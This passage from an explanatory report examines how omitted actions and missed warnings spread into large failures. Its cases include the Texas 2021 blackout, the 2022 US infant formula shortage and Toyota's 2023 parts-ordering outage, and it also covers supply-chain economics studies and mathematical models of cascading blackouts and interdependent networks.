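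In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) estimated a similar number of excess deaths in Spain over the same three days, 147, but their range runs from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more. Over the full week, Konstantinoudis and Riou's estimate for Spain drops to 72, and its range also includes zero. Some very frail people may have died only a few days earlier than they otherwise would have.

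The official count probably misses most of the deaths, though nobody knows exactly how many. The weather also mattered. New York's blackout came in August, while Spain's came on a mild spring day and could have killed many more people during a heatwave.

### Why the grid's condition matters

FirstEnergy's alarms stopped working 51 minutes before the first of the three lines failed, and the lack of alarms caused no harm in that time. Spain's wind and solar plants had also run on fixed settings before 28 April without causing a nationwide blackout. In both cases, the missing action did damage only once the grid had little margin left.

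A rough calculation shows why most control omissions go unnoticed. Suppose a region has 100 important lines, each of which fails once a year at random. If one fails and the operator does nothing for half an hour, the chance that another fails during that time is 100 × 0.5/8,760, or about 0.6%. An operator who made this mistake once a month would go about 15 years, on average, before a second line failed during one of those half-hours, and even then the grid might survive.

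The calculation would have been badly wrong for Ohio because it assumes that the failures are independent. When the first line failed there, the others carried more power and sagged towards the uncut trees. The neglected maintenance had made a second failure much more likely just when the operators needed to act. An AI system that ignored a lost line might therefore do no harm for years on a well-kept grid, but help cause a disaster within an hour if maintenance had been neglected.

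The time available also determines who can correct the mistake. If an AI adviser had failed to recommend load shedding in Ohio, an operator, a neighbouring company or MISO would still have had a chance to step in, although in 2003 none of them did. If an AI system directly controlling voltage in Spain had failed to act in the last 38 seconds, only other automatic equipment could have responded in time, and it would have had to be connected, correctly set and independent of the AI before the voltage began to rise.

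## How much damage follows when one system does not pass on what another needs?

The companies that failed to warn each other in Ohio in 2003 all ran parts of the same electric grid. The same kind of omission can also occur between industries, where neither side may know what the other depends on. In Texas in February 2021, a shortage of working power plants caused a blackout, during which utilities cut off power to sites that supplied gas to power plants. Missed warnings preceded a shortage of infant formula in the United States in 2022, and all of Toyota's car plants in Japan stopped in 2023 because orders for parts did not go through.

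The least damaging of these cases led to the loss of about a day's production, and the most damaging contributed to a disaster that killed at least 210 people. The damage depended mostly on whether the party that needed the message had a stock or a substitute.

### How Texas cut off its own gas

In February 2021, an arctic front brought the temperature in Austin down to 6 degrees Fahrenheit (−14 °C). Texans turned up their heating, and demand on the grid run by ERCOT reached a winter record of 69,871 megawatts on the evening of 14 February. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021) counts 1,045 generating units in Texas and nearby states that shut down, lost output or failed to start during the cold weather. For more than two days, ERCOT was missing an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation, nearly half of its record winter demand.

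Gas and power then dragged each other down in a loop:

1. The cold froze power plants and gas wells that their owners had not prepared for it.
2. Less gas reached the pipelines, so some gas-fired plants ran short of fuel.
3. ERCOT no longer had enough generation and, from 1:20 a.m. on 15 February, ordered utilities to cut off customers.
4. The utilities tried to spare critical customers such as hospitals and police stations, but most of the gas sites that the investigators surveyed were not listed as critical. Some of them lost power.
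5. Those sites produced or processed less gas, which left gas-fired plants with even less fuel.
6. With less generation available, ERCOT needed more power cuts, or the same cuts for longer.

The paperwork to protect gas sites from power cuts was missing, though it should have been in place months earlier. ERCOT decides how much power to cut, but the utilities choose which customers lose it, and ERCOT did not foresee that they would cut off the gas supply to its power plants. The gas companies knew what their sites did, but the state's form for requesting protection excluded "field services", which could have discouraged companies with gas wells from applying.

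The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) runs the grid north of ERCOT's. Two grid companies in its area managed without the paperwork by contacting gas companies during the emergency. They either left the gas sites connected or checked that the sites had their own generators. Another grid company in the area cut power to some wells and said nobody had contacted it about the effect on gas supplies.

After a cold spell in February 2011, investigators had already named power cuts as one of three main causes of lost gas production, along with frozen wells and icy roads.

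A loop like this can make load shedding much less effective. Suppose that every 1,000 megawatts of cuts takes away the gas that power plants need to generate 200 megawatts. The operator must then cut another 200, which removes 40 more, and so on until the total reaches 1,250. If the loss were 500 megawatts for every 1,000 cut, the total would be 2,000. If it were the full 1,000, load shedding would achieve nothing. These figures are invented, and the real ones for Texas are unknown.

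### How much the loop added

The loop between gas and electricity supply probably made the Texas blackout worse, but it was not the main cause. Freezing and other effects of the weather accounted for 58% of the decline in gas production. Loss of power accounted for 21.5% or 23.5% (FERC and NERC give both figures). That share includes sites that lost power because the storm had brought down lines, which the investigators could not separate from sites that utilities had cut off.

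The timing also suggests that load shedding played a limited role. Loss of power already accounted for 18.1% of the decline in gas production in the 24 hours to 9 a.m. on 15 February, and most of that period came before any load shedding. On 17 February, the worst day for gas, it accounted for 21.6%. Production had fallen further by then, so the amount of gas lost to power cuts grew by more than the rise in the percentage. But 60% of the gas-fired units that had fuel supply problems at some point had them before ERCOT ordered its first cut.

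Problems with gas supply caused 27.3% of all the generating failures. If loss of power caused 23.5% of those, it caused roughly 6% of the total, and load shedding accounted for only part of that. This estimate assumes that plants lost fuel in proportion to the decline in production, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Even so, frozen equipment clearly did much more harm than the missing registrations. The freezing failures were largely due to omitted maintenance, since 81% of them happened at temperatures the units were supposed to withstand.

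Another failure to coordinate may have mattered as much. Many gas-fired plants had contracts that allowed suppliers or pipelines to serve other customers first. Of the units that had fuel problems, only 29% had contracts that guaranteed both the gas and its transport. Forecasts of winter capacity still assumed that all gas-fired plants would have enough fuel to run at full output. SPP expected almost 30,000 megawatts from gas, and at the worst moment fuel problems had made more than half of that unavailable.

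Better information about the contracts could have shown operators months in advance how little spare capacity they really had, though it would not have produced more gas. FERC and NERC recommended that plant owners tell grid operators what share of their capacity would be reliable in cold weather.

### Minutes from a total blackout

ERCOT's grid came closest to collapse in the early hours of 15 February. Plants were failing faster than operators were cutting demand, and frequency fell below the level at which about 17,000 megawatts of generation would disconnect automatically after nine minutes. Losing that generation could have blacked out the whole grid. Frequency stayed below that level for more than four minutes before operators cut enough demand to bring it back up.

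This happened within about 40 minutes of the first cut, probably too soon for the loss of power at gas sites to have had much effect. The loop more likely prolonged the emergency than caused its most dangerous moment. ERCOT's operators had also cut power to some customers, which FirstEnergy's did not do in 2003, and it worked.

The cuts were supposed to rotate so that no one would be without power for long. But they reached 20,000 megawatts, and utilities had to keep critical customers connected and hold at least a quarter of the load in reserve for automatic shedding. That left too few other circuits to rotate the cuts among. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days.

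At least 210 people died, most of them in connection with the power cuts. The causes included hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and medical conditions that the cold made worse. The official count could be too low, as it probably was in Spain in 2025.

Authorities told more than 14 million people to boil their water because pipes had burst and power cuts had lowered the water pressure. The city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations.

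Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the Texas economy lost $80 billion to $130 billion. In a separate analysis, the bank found that production in the state's refining and petrochemical sector fell by half between January and February, and predicted that supply chains would be affected until the end of the year. Nobody has worked out how much of the total loss came from the missing registrations, and the 6% figure above is too crude for that purpose.

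Neighbouring grids did better partly because they could import more power to replace their own. ERCOT has few connections to other grids and could import at most 1,220 megawatts. MISO's imports from the east, where the weather was milder, reached nearly 13,000 megawatts, and some of this power went on to SPP. SPP shed load for a little over four hours in total, and ERCOT for nearly three days. ERCOT had also lost more generation, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

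In June 2021, Texas passed a law requiring officials to map the state's electricity supply chain, including the gas sites that power plants depend on. Regulators also had to write rules for designating gas sites as critical customers, and only sites prepared for severe weather could qualify. That condition makes sense because keeping the power on at a frozen well does little to maintain the gas supply.

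### Four warnings about one factory

Warnings about infant formula did not reach the right people even within a single agency. In February 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found *Cronobacter*, a bacterium that can kill young babies, at a factory in Sturgis, Michigan. The owner, Abbott, recalled some of its powdered formula and stopped production there. By then, information about problems at the factory had existed for more than two years.

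HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Food and Drug Administration's Inspection and Recall Process Should Be Improved* (2024) describes how slowly it travelled:

| Information | When it first existed or arrived | When it reached those who needed it |
|---|---|---|
| *Cronobacter* in two batches of finished formula | September 2019 and June 2020 | September 2021, during an FDA inspection |
| A whistleblower's first complaint | 19 February 2021 | 7 June 2022 |
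| A report of an infected baby | 20 September 2021 | After that week's inspection had ended |
| The whistleblower's second complaint | 21 October 2021 | 14 February 2022, for the FDA's leaders |

Someone at the FDA archived the first complaint, an email, by mistake. The post of complaints coordinator was vacant, and the people covering it had other work. The FDA found the email only because a journalist's enquiry prompted a search.

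The whistleblower's lawyer sent the second complaint by courier to seven FDA officials, including the acting commissioner. The copies for the agency's leaders never reached them, probably because the pandemic had left the mailroom short of staff. The lawyer also emailed the complaint to district staff, who confirmed receiving it, but the FDA had no procedure for passing such complaints upwards.

The report of the infected baby arrived on the day an inspection of the factory began. The investigator had already checked the factory's record of complaints, and the FDA's software could not alert investigators to new complaints. The staff who handled the report did not know that a colleague was at the factory.

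Abbott did not tell the FDA about the two contaminated batches. The law did not require it to, because Abbott had not distributed them, so this was not an omission in the sense used here. The rules had left a gap, as with solar plants in Spain.

### Would faster warnings have prevented the shortage?

The FDA started its next inspection of the factory 102 days after the second complaint, and its officials have admitted that this was too slow. The HHS Office of Inspector General argues that with better procedures and powers, the FDA could have found the underlying problems and made Abbott correct them.

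The link to the illnesses is uncertain. The FDA received reports of four babies who were hospitalized after drinking formula from the factory, two of whom died. Bacteria from the two babies whose samples were available did not match the strains found at the factory. The FDA therefore objected to the suggestion that faster action might have prevented the illnesses.

Faster action also might not have prevented the shortage, because the shortage came from closing the factory. If inspectors had found the same contamination in November 2021, Abbott might have closed the factory then. An earlier warning would have helped if it had allowed Abbott to fix the problems without a long shutdown, or if it had given other manufacturers time to produce more.

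Other agencies had very little time to prepare. The FDA told the Department of Agriculture about the problem on 11 February, six days before the recall, and sent a memo to other government agencies on 16 February. Manufacturers had no duty to tell the FDA when they expected an interruption in supply until December 2022, when Congress required them to do so within five business days.

The FDA has since fixed most of the faults in its procedures. Fortune (2024) reports that it set up a team of investigators who inspect only makers of infant formula and other critical foods. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, the FDA had dealt with eight of the audit's nine recommendations by April 2026. The ninth, on procedures for ordering infant formula recalls, was still open.

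### Why other brands did not fill the gap

Abbott had about 40% of the US formula market, and the Sturgis factory made about 40% of Abbott's US supply, so the closure removed roughly 16% of the country's formula. A loss of that size might have been manageable, because most healthy babies can drink another brand and the remaining factories could increase production.

The National Academies' *2022 Infant Formula Shortage and Response* (2024) describes how household stockpiling undercut efforts to increase supply. Other US manufacturers raised their output, and Abbott flew in formula every day from its factory in Ireland, but parents who feared running out bought more than they needed. In a survey of 178 families, 20% had at least four weeks' supply at home during the shortage. Some stockpiling was accidental. Manufacturers had switched to larger tubs to get more formula out of their factories,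 and families who tried several brands ended up with opened tubs their babies could not tolerate. The country had more formula than was visible in stores, but much of it was in homes that did not need it or could not use it.

Contracts also got in the way. More than half of US infant formula goes to families in WIC, a federal food programme for mothers and young children on low incomes. Each state's programme normally provides one manufacturer's brand in specified container sizes. The Department of Agriculture started to waive such rules on 20 February, three days after the recall. It could do so only because nationwide disaster declarations for COVID-19 were still in force.

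The shortage then spread to states that had never relied on Abbott and had WIC contracts with its competitors. The competitors could earn more by sending formula to states where Abbott held the contract, because those states paid full price for other brands.

Babies who need special formula for metabolic disorders were in the greatest danger. They cannot switch to an ordinary brand, and the Sturgis factory made all of Abbott's formula for these disorders. The quantities are small, so an estimate of damage based on tonnes or sales would barely reflect the most serious part of the shortage.

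Recovery was slow. A flood closed the factory for a second time in 2022. Some emergency waivers for ordinary formula lasted until the end of April 2023, and those for babies with special medical needs until the end of June. Shops may not have been short of formula for that long, since officials had good reason to keep the waivers until they were sure of the supply. The National Academies also criticised the response in their findings, saying that many measures had started too late.

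### Toyota's missing parts orders

The halt at Toyota was much shorter and had a simpler cause. On 27 August 2023, staff deleted and reorganised data during routine maintenance of the servers that process parts orders. The servers ran out of disk space, and the ordering system stopped working. Toyota says the backup ran on the same system and failed in the same way, a clear example of common-cause failure.

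According to Toyota, the failure had stopped 28 production lines at all 14 of its Japanese plants by the evening shift on 29 August. Tom's Hardware's *Toyota Shut Down 14 Factories Due to 'Insufficient Disk Space'* cites an estimate that these plants make about a third of Toyota's cars worldwide, and a suggestion that the company's "just-in-time" method made the problem worse. Under this method, a factory keeps only the parts it is about to use, which saves money on storage but leaves little to work with when orders stop.

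Engineers moved the data to a larger server on 29 August. Most lines were due to restart the next morning and the rest later that day.

Toyota's suppliers could still make parts and its plants could still build cars, so production could resume as soon as the system could pass on orders again. If the plants lost a day and a half out of about 250 working days, they lost about 0.6% of their annual output, and Toyota could have made up some of that with overtime.

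The fault was also easy to notice because production stopped within about a day. The FDA's email caused no visible disruption and stayed archived for more than 15 months.

| | What did not arrive | Stock or substitute | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Notice of which gas sites were critical | Very limited imports of power | Nearly three days of ordered power cuts |
| Infant formula | Warnings about the factory and the coming shortage | Other brands and imports, but few options for some sick babies | Some emergency rules lasted about 16 months |
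| Toyota | Orders for parts | Few spare parts, and a backup with the same fault | About two days |

### How economists measure the spread

Economists can learn little from three well-known cases about what usually happens when a supplier fails to deliver. To measure that, they need many disruptions unrelated to the customers' own problems, and natural disasters provide them.

Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, used major US disasters over about 30 years. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales, which allowed the researchers to link suppliers to customers. They counted a supplier as hit if a disaster struck the county where it had its headquarters. They then compared the customers of these suppliers with other companies, using an equation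 that in simplified form is:

Sales growth = β₀ + β₁ × (a supplier was hit) + β₂ × (the company itself was hit) + company effect + quarter effect + error

Sales growth is the change from the same quarter a year earlier, when the disaster struck. Each term in brackets is 1 if true and 0 if false. The company effect allows for some companies always growing faster than others, and the quarter effect allows for booms and recessions that affect everyone. β₁ is then the change in growth associated with a disaster at a supplier.

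Growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, so a company that would have grown by 5% grew by 2% to 3% instead. Sales did not later rise above their normal level, which suggests that the customers had lost those sales for good. The customers' share prices fell by about 1%.

The researchers found that disasters at a supplier had no effect on the customer at times when the two companies were not doing business with each other. This suggests that missing parts hurt the customers, rather than a drop in spending across the whole region. The results were also similar after accounting for where the customers' own sites were.

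### What happens when there is no substitute

Barrot and Sauvagnat found that customers' sales and share prices fell significantly only when a disaster hit a supplier that would be hard to replace. They identified such suppliers in three ways: by whether the suppliers' goods were of a standard type, by how much the suppliers spent on research and by how many patents they held.

The customer's other suppliers also lost sales, even though the disaster had not hit them. In a hypothetical case, a factory sells pumps for $100 each, and every pump needs a $2 valve that only one company makes. If that company delivers 20% fewer valves, the factory makes 20% fewer pumps and buys 20% fewer motors and casings. The factory loses $50 of sales for every $1 of valves that does not arrive. If the pumps could use any valve, the factory could buy from another company and would lose no sales.

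Across their whole sample, Barrot and Sauvagnat estimate that every dollar of sales lost by suppliers led to $2.40 of lost sales among their customers. That is well above one, so the damage grew as it spread. It is also far below the $50 in the example. The suppliers in the study provided only a small share of their customers' inputs, so many customers must have found a way to keep producing. (Lost sales also overstate the economic loss, because a factory that makes fewer pumps saves the cost of the motors and casings.)

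Later work supports the importance of substitutes. *The Effect of Supply Base Diversification on the Propagation of Shocks* (Bahal, Jenkins and Lenzo, 2022) found that disasters at suppliers reduced customers' sales growth by 30% on average, but by less for companies that bought from many suppliers or from many places. The 30% is most likely a share of the growth rate, so a company growing by 10% a year would instead grow by 7%, close to the earlier result.

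The two studies rely on similar data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. The 2025 version by Bahal and colleagues covers 52 major US disasters between 1978 and 2017 and about 95,000 company-quarters (one company's results for one quarter). Like Barrot and Sauvagnat's study, it links listed companies through the customers they report. Such data omit small private suppliers and links that account for less than a tenth of a supplier's sales. However, Barrot and Sauvagnat repeated their analysis with another set of links that was not limited to listed companies, and the results held.

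A company's headquarters may also be far from its factories. In the earlier study, suppliers had an average of 60% of their employees at headquarters. Some of the suppliers counted as hit must have kept working normally, so the true effect of a disruption is probably larger than the estimate.

### From floods to missing messages

None of these companies lost a supplier because software failed to send an order. In a summary for the economics website VoxEU, Barrot and Sauvagnat write that their results plausibly extend to other disruptions, such as strikes, and to supplies that pass between divisions of one company. The results could reasonably extend to missing orders too, because a factory without valves has the same problem whatever caused the shortage.

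A missing order should usually cause a shorter halt than a flood, because the order can go out as soon as someone notices, while a flood can destroy equipment that takes months to replace. But everyone knows about a flood, and customers can start looking for another supplier the same day. If an AI purchasing system silently stopped ordering one type of valve, factory staff might not find out until the last box was empty.

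Stocks matter because they give people time to notice an omission. Suppose a factory keeps ten days' worth of valves, and a replacement order takes four days to arrive. If someone notices the missing order within six days, production continues. If nobody notices for nine days, the factory stops for three. With only one day's stock, it would stop for at least three days even if someone noticed at once.

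Stocks absorb most short omissions completely, and such omissions rarely appear in any record. The electric grid is at the other extreme because it stores very little power. Infant formula falls in between. Shops and families had stocks that should have softened the shortage, but parents stocked up further when they heard about it, which made it worse.

### Does the damage come from nobody seeing the whole?

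Heathrow's dependence on one supply point, which National Grid and NESO say they did not know about, fits the description of a coordination omission in which each party does its own job properly and nobody can see the danger. The cases in this section fit that description less well, so they give weaker support to the conclusion that coordination omissions are the most damaging kind.

In Texas, anyone who read the report on the 2011 cold spell could have learned that power cuts reduce gas production. The FDA had received three of the four warnings about Sturgis before the end of October 2021, and the fourth was in Abbott's files. Toyota owned its ordering system, the backup and the plants. In each case, at least one organisation had enough information to see the danger, or could easily have obtained it. It lacked someone whose job was to put that information together, or a test that would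 have exposed the fault.

The claim that these omissions do the most damage is also doubtful. Texas was by far the most destructive of the three cases, but most of the harm there began with frozen equipment. Neglected maintenance alone started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. Coordination omissions seem more often to worsen a disaster already under way, or to remove a chance to prevent one. Their share of the damage is therefore hard to measure, and investigators may underestimate it.

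Stocks and substitutes probably absorb most coordination failures, but the total damage can still be large. A company can lose a hundred ordinary messages with little harm and then lose one about the only source of something it cannot do without. The average effect of 2 to 3 percentage points combines customers that the disaster hardly affected with others that must have lost much more.

AI could change this balance in either direction. Software that compared every new complaint with the list of current inspections could have alerted the FDA's investigator to the infected baby before the inspection ended. But an AI system that sorted complaints could also make the same mistake as the employee who archived the email, and repeat it with every complaint of that type.

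In 2021, two grid companies kept gas sites running because their staff asked a question that no procedure required. If an AI system had used the official list to choose which customers to cut off, nothing would have prompted that question. If the gas company's AI had also relied on that list to decide whether to warn anyone, neither side would have discovered that the list was incomplete.

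## How far do failures spread in models of connected networks?

The Texas blackout happened once, so nobody can observe how far the failures would have spread if the gas sites had been on the list of critical customers. Researchers can change that condition in a mathematical model and simulate the blackout again. The simplest models show how a small change in the way failures spread can greatly increase the damage, but they leave out most of how electricity behaves, and more realistic models contradict some of their conclusions.

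### How one failure becomes ten

The branching ratio, r, is the average number of further failures that each failure triggers directly. If r is 0.7, ten failures trigger seven more on average, those seven trigger about five, and the chain eventually dies out. Starting from a single failure, the average total is:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

If each failure directly causes r more on average, one failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − r) failures in total, counting itself. That is about 3.3 when r is 0.7 and 10 when r is 0.9. The formula holds only while r is below 1. When r is above 1, the chain may still die out by chance, but it may also continue until nothing is left to fail.

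Very large cascades become more common much faster than the average size grows. *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) gives an approximate formula for the chance that a cascade stops at n failures. The chance falls in proportion to n^−1.5 up to a cut-off of about 1/(r − 1 − ln r), and much faster beyond it. The table applies the formula to three values of r.

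| Branching ratio | Average total | Cut-off | Chance of 100 failures or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 18 | 1 in 34,000 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 43 | 1 in 700 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 187 | 1 in 57 |

Raising r from 0.7 to 0.9 triples the average cascade size but makes a cascade of at least 100 failures nearly 600 times as likely. An operator who watched only the average would underestimate how much the risk of large cascades had grown.

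Counting only one type of failure can also lead to underestimating r. Suppose that each power failure triggers an average of 0.5 more power failures and 0.3 communication failures, and that each communication failure triggers 0.5 more of its own type and 0.3 power failures. A power company that looked only at its own equipment would put r at 0.5 and expect a total of two failures. But each failure triggers 0.8 others on average, so the expected total is five, about three of them power failures. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) found the same effect in simulated blackouts when it counted failed lines together with lost load or isolated parts of the grid.

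### What outage records show

Utilities record when each line fails, so researchers can estimate r for a real grid. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) sorts 10,942 automatic line outages from 14 years at one North American utility into cascades and generations. A new cascade starts when at least an hour has passed since the last outage. Within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute starts a new generation.

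Of the 6,687 cascades, 84% ended with the first generation. On average, each outage led to 0.28 outages in the next generation, so the grid was normally far from the point where failures sustain themselves. The 7,911 initial outages grew to a total of 10,942, about 1.4 per initial outage, as the formula predicts.

However, the formula wrongly assumes that r is constant. There were only 0.17 second-generation outages for every initial one. The ratio then rose to 0.37, 0.55 and 0.63, and it was mostly between 0.7 and 0.9 later in the cascades. If it had stayed at 0.28, the utility would have expected about 0.02 outages ten steps after the initial ones in the whole 14 years, but it recorded 40.

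One reason is that a grid gets weaker as it loses lines. Another is probably that long cascades tend to happen on days when conditions were already bad. In *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017) split the same records by cause and found an r of 0.13 in cascades without a weather-related outage and 0.55 in cascades with one. The 0.55 is probably too high, because a storm can bring down several lines independently within an hour and the method counts them as one cascade.

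Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, fitted a curve to the number of generations in each cascade. The curve implies that about 0.5% of all cascades, but 3.7% of those during storms, last for ten generations or more. An estimate of r from ordinary days would therefore be of little use for predicting what a missed action could do during a storm.

The records also show that lines often fail together at the start. The 2017 study found that 12% of initial outages involved several lines at once, compared with the 0.2% at most that would be expected if lines failed independently. A likely reason is that some substation faults disconnect two lines together. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024), which also uses data from a second operator, found that the number of lines lost in these rapid events has a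 heavy tail, meaning that large events are rare but much more common than if each line failed independently.

### Two networks that need each other

The best-known model of interdependence comes from Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. It has two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each node in one network depends on one node in the other, and each needs its partner to work. A failure then spreads as follows:

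1. Some nodes in the first network fail at random, and so do their partners in the second.
2. These losses break the first network into pieces. Only nodes in the largest piece keep working, and the rest fail.
3. The partners of those nodes fail too, which breaks up the second network.
4. Nodes outside the second network's largest piece fail, along with their partners in the first network, and the process repeats until no more nodes fail.

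Suppose that the links within each network are random and that each node has four on average. Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage and P the share still working at the end. The chance that a node has at least one working neighbour is 1 − e^(−4P). In a single network, a node works if it survived the initial damage and has a working neighbour. With two networks, its partner must have a working neighbour as well, so the chance appears twice:

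One network: P = p(1 − e^(−4P))

Two networks: P = p(1 − e^(−4P))²

Solving these equations for different amounts of initial damage gives:

| Nodes that survive initially | Still working, one network | Still working, two networks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

A single network shrinks gradually and disappears only when the initial survivors fall to 25% of the nodes. The paired networks collapse when the initial survivors fall below about 61% (2.4554 divided by the average number of links per node). At that threshold, the share of nodes still working drops from about 31% to zero.

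The collapse is sudden because small groups of working nodes cannot sustain each other across two networks. If only 5% of nodes were working, a node would have an 18% chance of having a working neighbour, but the chance that both it and its partner in the other network had one would be about 3%.

The collapse still takes time. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020), a review that Buldyrev co-wrote, describes a long stage near the threshold in which the number of working nodes falls very slowly before it plunges. The review suggests that a small effort at that stage could stop the cascade. That would require recognising the slow decline as dangerous, which an AI monitor that looked only for large changes might not do.

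Networks that depend less on each other fail more gradually. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviews simulations in which only some nodes need a partner in the other network, perhaps because the rest have emergency power. The networks collapsed abruptly when 80% of nodes were dependent, but declined smoothly when only 10% were. If a backup generator did not start, its node would become dependent again.

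### Did this happen in Italy?

The standard illustration of this model is the blackout that spread across Italy on 28 September 2003. Havlin and colleagues show it running on a map of Italy's power stations and communication servers. When one power station fails, four servers lose power, and three more then lose contact with the main communication network. The power stations that rely on these servers shut down, which cuts others off from the grid, and eventually more than half of the system is down.

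The map shows real locations, but how the servers and power stations depend on each other is assumed. The model connects each server to the nearest power station, gives it no backup supply, and shuts down every power station that loses its server. The caption describes the result as a "cartoon of a typical cascade", so it is not a reconstruction of what happened in 2003.

Accounts of Italy's blackout differ. Valdez and colleagues write that failures in communication and transport sped up the failure of the grid. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) cites reports that communication failures hindered the restoration of power, which would have made the blackout longer but not larger in area. It also notes that grid control networks do not run over the public internet and that most of their nodes have batteries.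 The blackout is therefore weak evidence that failures spread back and forth between power and communications as they do in the model.

### Models that calculate power flow

When a line fails in a real grid, the laws of electricity determine which other lines take up its load. The OPA model includes a simplified version of those laws. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the University of Alaska and a power engineering research centre developed it, and Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues describe it in *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network*. Each simulated day, every line has a small chance of failing at random. After a failure, the model adjusts the power plants to meet demand and cuts off customers only where necessary. Any line overloaded during this step then fails with a fixed probability, about 3% in the version with 2,114 lines.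 The model repeats the adjustment until no more lines fail, and the size of the blackout is the demand it has cut.

OPA also simulates decades of growth. Demand rises by about 2% a year, and lines involved in a blackout get 7% more capacity. Rising demand loads the grid more heavily until blackouts prompt upgrades. Dobson and colleagues argued in 2007 that these opposing pressures keep real grids close to the point where large cascades become common. In their simulations, some upgrades initially reduced blackouts but led to more large ones later.

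Related models include hidden failures. When one line disconnects, it can expose a faulty relay on a neighbouring line, and the relay then disconnects that line even though the line has no fault.

These models reproduce the general pattern of real blackout sizes. In records from several countries, the frequency of blackouts falls with size roughly as a power law, size^−a. Dobson and colleagues list estimates of a between 1.3 and 2.0 for North America and between 1.6 and 1.9 for Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China. OPA and a hidden-failure model both gave 1.6. At that value, blackouts of at least ten times a given size are about a quarter as frequent as blackouts of at least that size. Carreras, Newman and Dobson later confirmed the heavy tail in North American records in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (2016).

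OPA has also passed more detailed tests. On two models of the western North American grid, it matched the distribution of blackout sizes, the number of lines lost and the way r rises during a cascade. It then failed badly on a 19,402-node model of the same grid. Many of the added lines were branches at the edge of the grid, where one failure always cuts somebody off. When the researchers reduced the chance of an overloaded line failing on these branches to a tenth of its previous value, the match was good again.

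The researchers had a physical reason for treating the branches differently, but they chose the tenfold reduction because it fitted the data. The match is therefore weaker evidence for the model than a correct prediction would have been. It shows that OPA can represent the western grid, but not how well the model would do on a grid whose blackout record the researchers had not seen.

### Why similar blackout sizes prove little

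A simple branching process with r close to 1 gives a value of 1.5, almost the same as OPA, although it contains no lines, power plants or voltages. The comparison with real figures is rough because the process counts failures, while most of those figures measure power or energy. Models with very different mechanisms can produce similar blackout sizes, so we cannot tell from a good match which mechanism is responsible.

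*Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) offers another explanation for the heavy tail in blackout sizes. A few cities use far more electricity than most towns, and under certain assumptions this alone produces the heavy tail, because any blackout that reaches a large city is large. The paper also says there is too little statistical evidence for the OPA creators' view that real grids drive themselves towards a critical point. If demand is the true cause, we can infer less from the heavy tail about how failures spread.

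The results can also depend on how a model treats overloaded lines. In some models, blackout sizes follow a power law, while others produce either very small or very large blackouts and little in between. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, found that the outcome changes with how much overload a line can tolerate and with the rules for removing overloaded lines. According to Valdez and colleagues, models that remove one overloaded line at a time tend to give the power law, because the power flows settle again before the next line fails, while models that remove all overloaded lines at once tend to give the split between small and very large blackouts.

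OPA may be least accurate about the failures most relevant to neglected maintenance. In 2015, Dobson and colleagues compared it with the utility's outage records and found that it was accurate about how often failures jump long distances but produced too few failures close to the previous one. They suggested that better modelling of protective equipment, including hidden failures, might correct this. A simulation that leaves out faulty relays would probably understate the harm from skipping relay tests.

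### Electricity does not spread like a contagion

In many network models, failures pass from neighbour to neighbour, like an infection. But in a power grid, a failure can overload a line far away.

In the same outage records, only 17% of the steps from one generation to the next in cascades that spread were to a neighbouring line. Another 23% were repeat failures of the same line, and the remaining 60% were to lines farther away. Half of the steps covered more than 100 miles of line, and one in eight covered more than 400.

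Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested whether a map of connections is enough to predict a blackout. They removed nodes from models of 40 areas in the eastern US grid and measured the damage in two ways. For the topological measure, they used only the pattern of connections to count how many power plants each place could no longer reach. For the other, they calculated power flows, disconnected overloaded lines and added up the unserved demand.

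The two measures were only mildly correlated, at 0.48 across all simulations, where 1 is a perfect match. For random failures, which are closest to most omissions, the correlation was 0.21, so the topological measure accounted for only about 4% of the variation in blackout size. Many simulations in which places lost contact with fewer than 10% of the power plants still ended in very large blackouts. Hines and colleagues concluded that topological measures can show general trends but are misleading on their own.

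Supporters of the simpler models accept part of this criticism. Valdez and colleagues write that such models show how a system might behave but cannot precisely predict how a particular one will. They add that models with all the technical details have so many parameters that it is hard to see why anything happens. The 61% figure is therefore useful for explaining why interdependence can cause sudden collapse, but it is not a safety limit for a real grid.

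### When more coupling reduces the risk

In the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, a connection between two networks can only pass on failures. Power companies connect a grid to a communication network so that operators can monitor the grid and send commands, and Korkali and colleagues built a model that includes this benefit.

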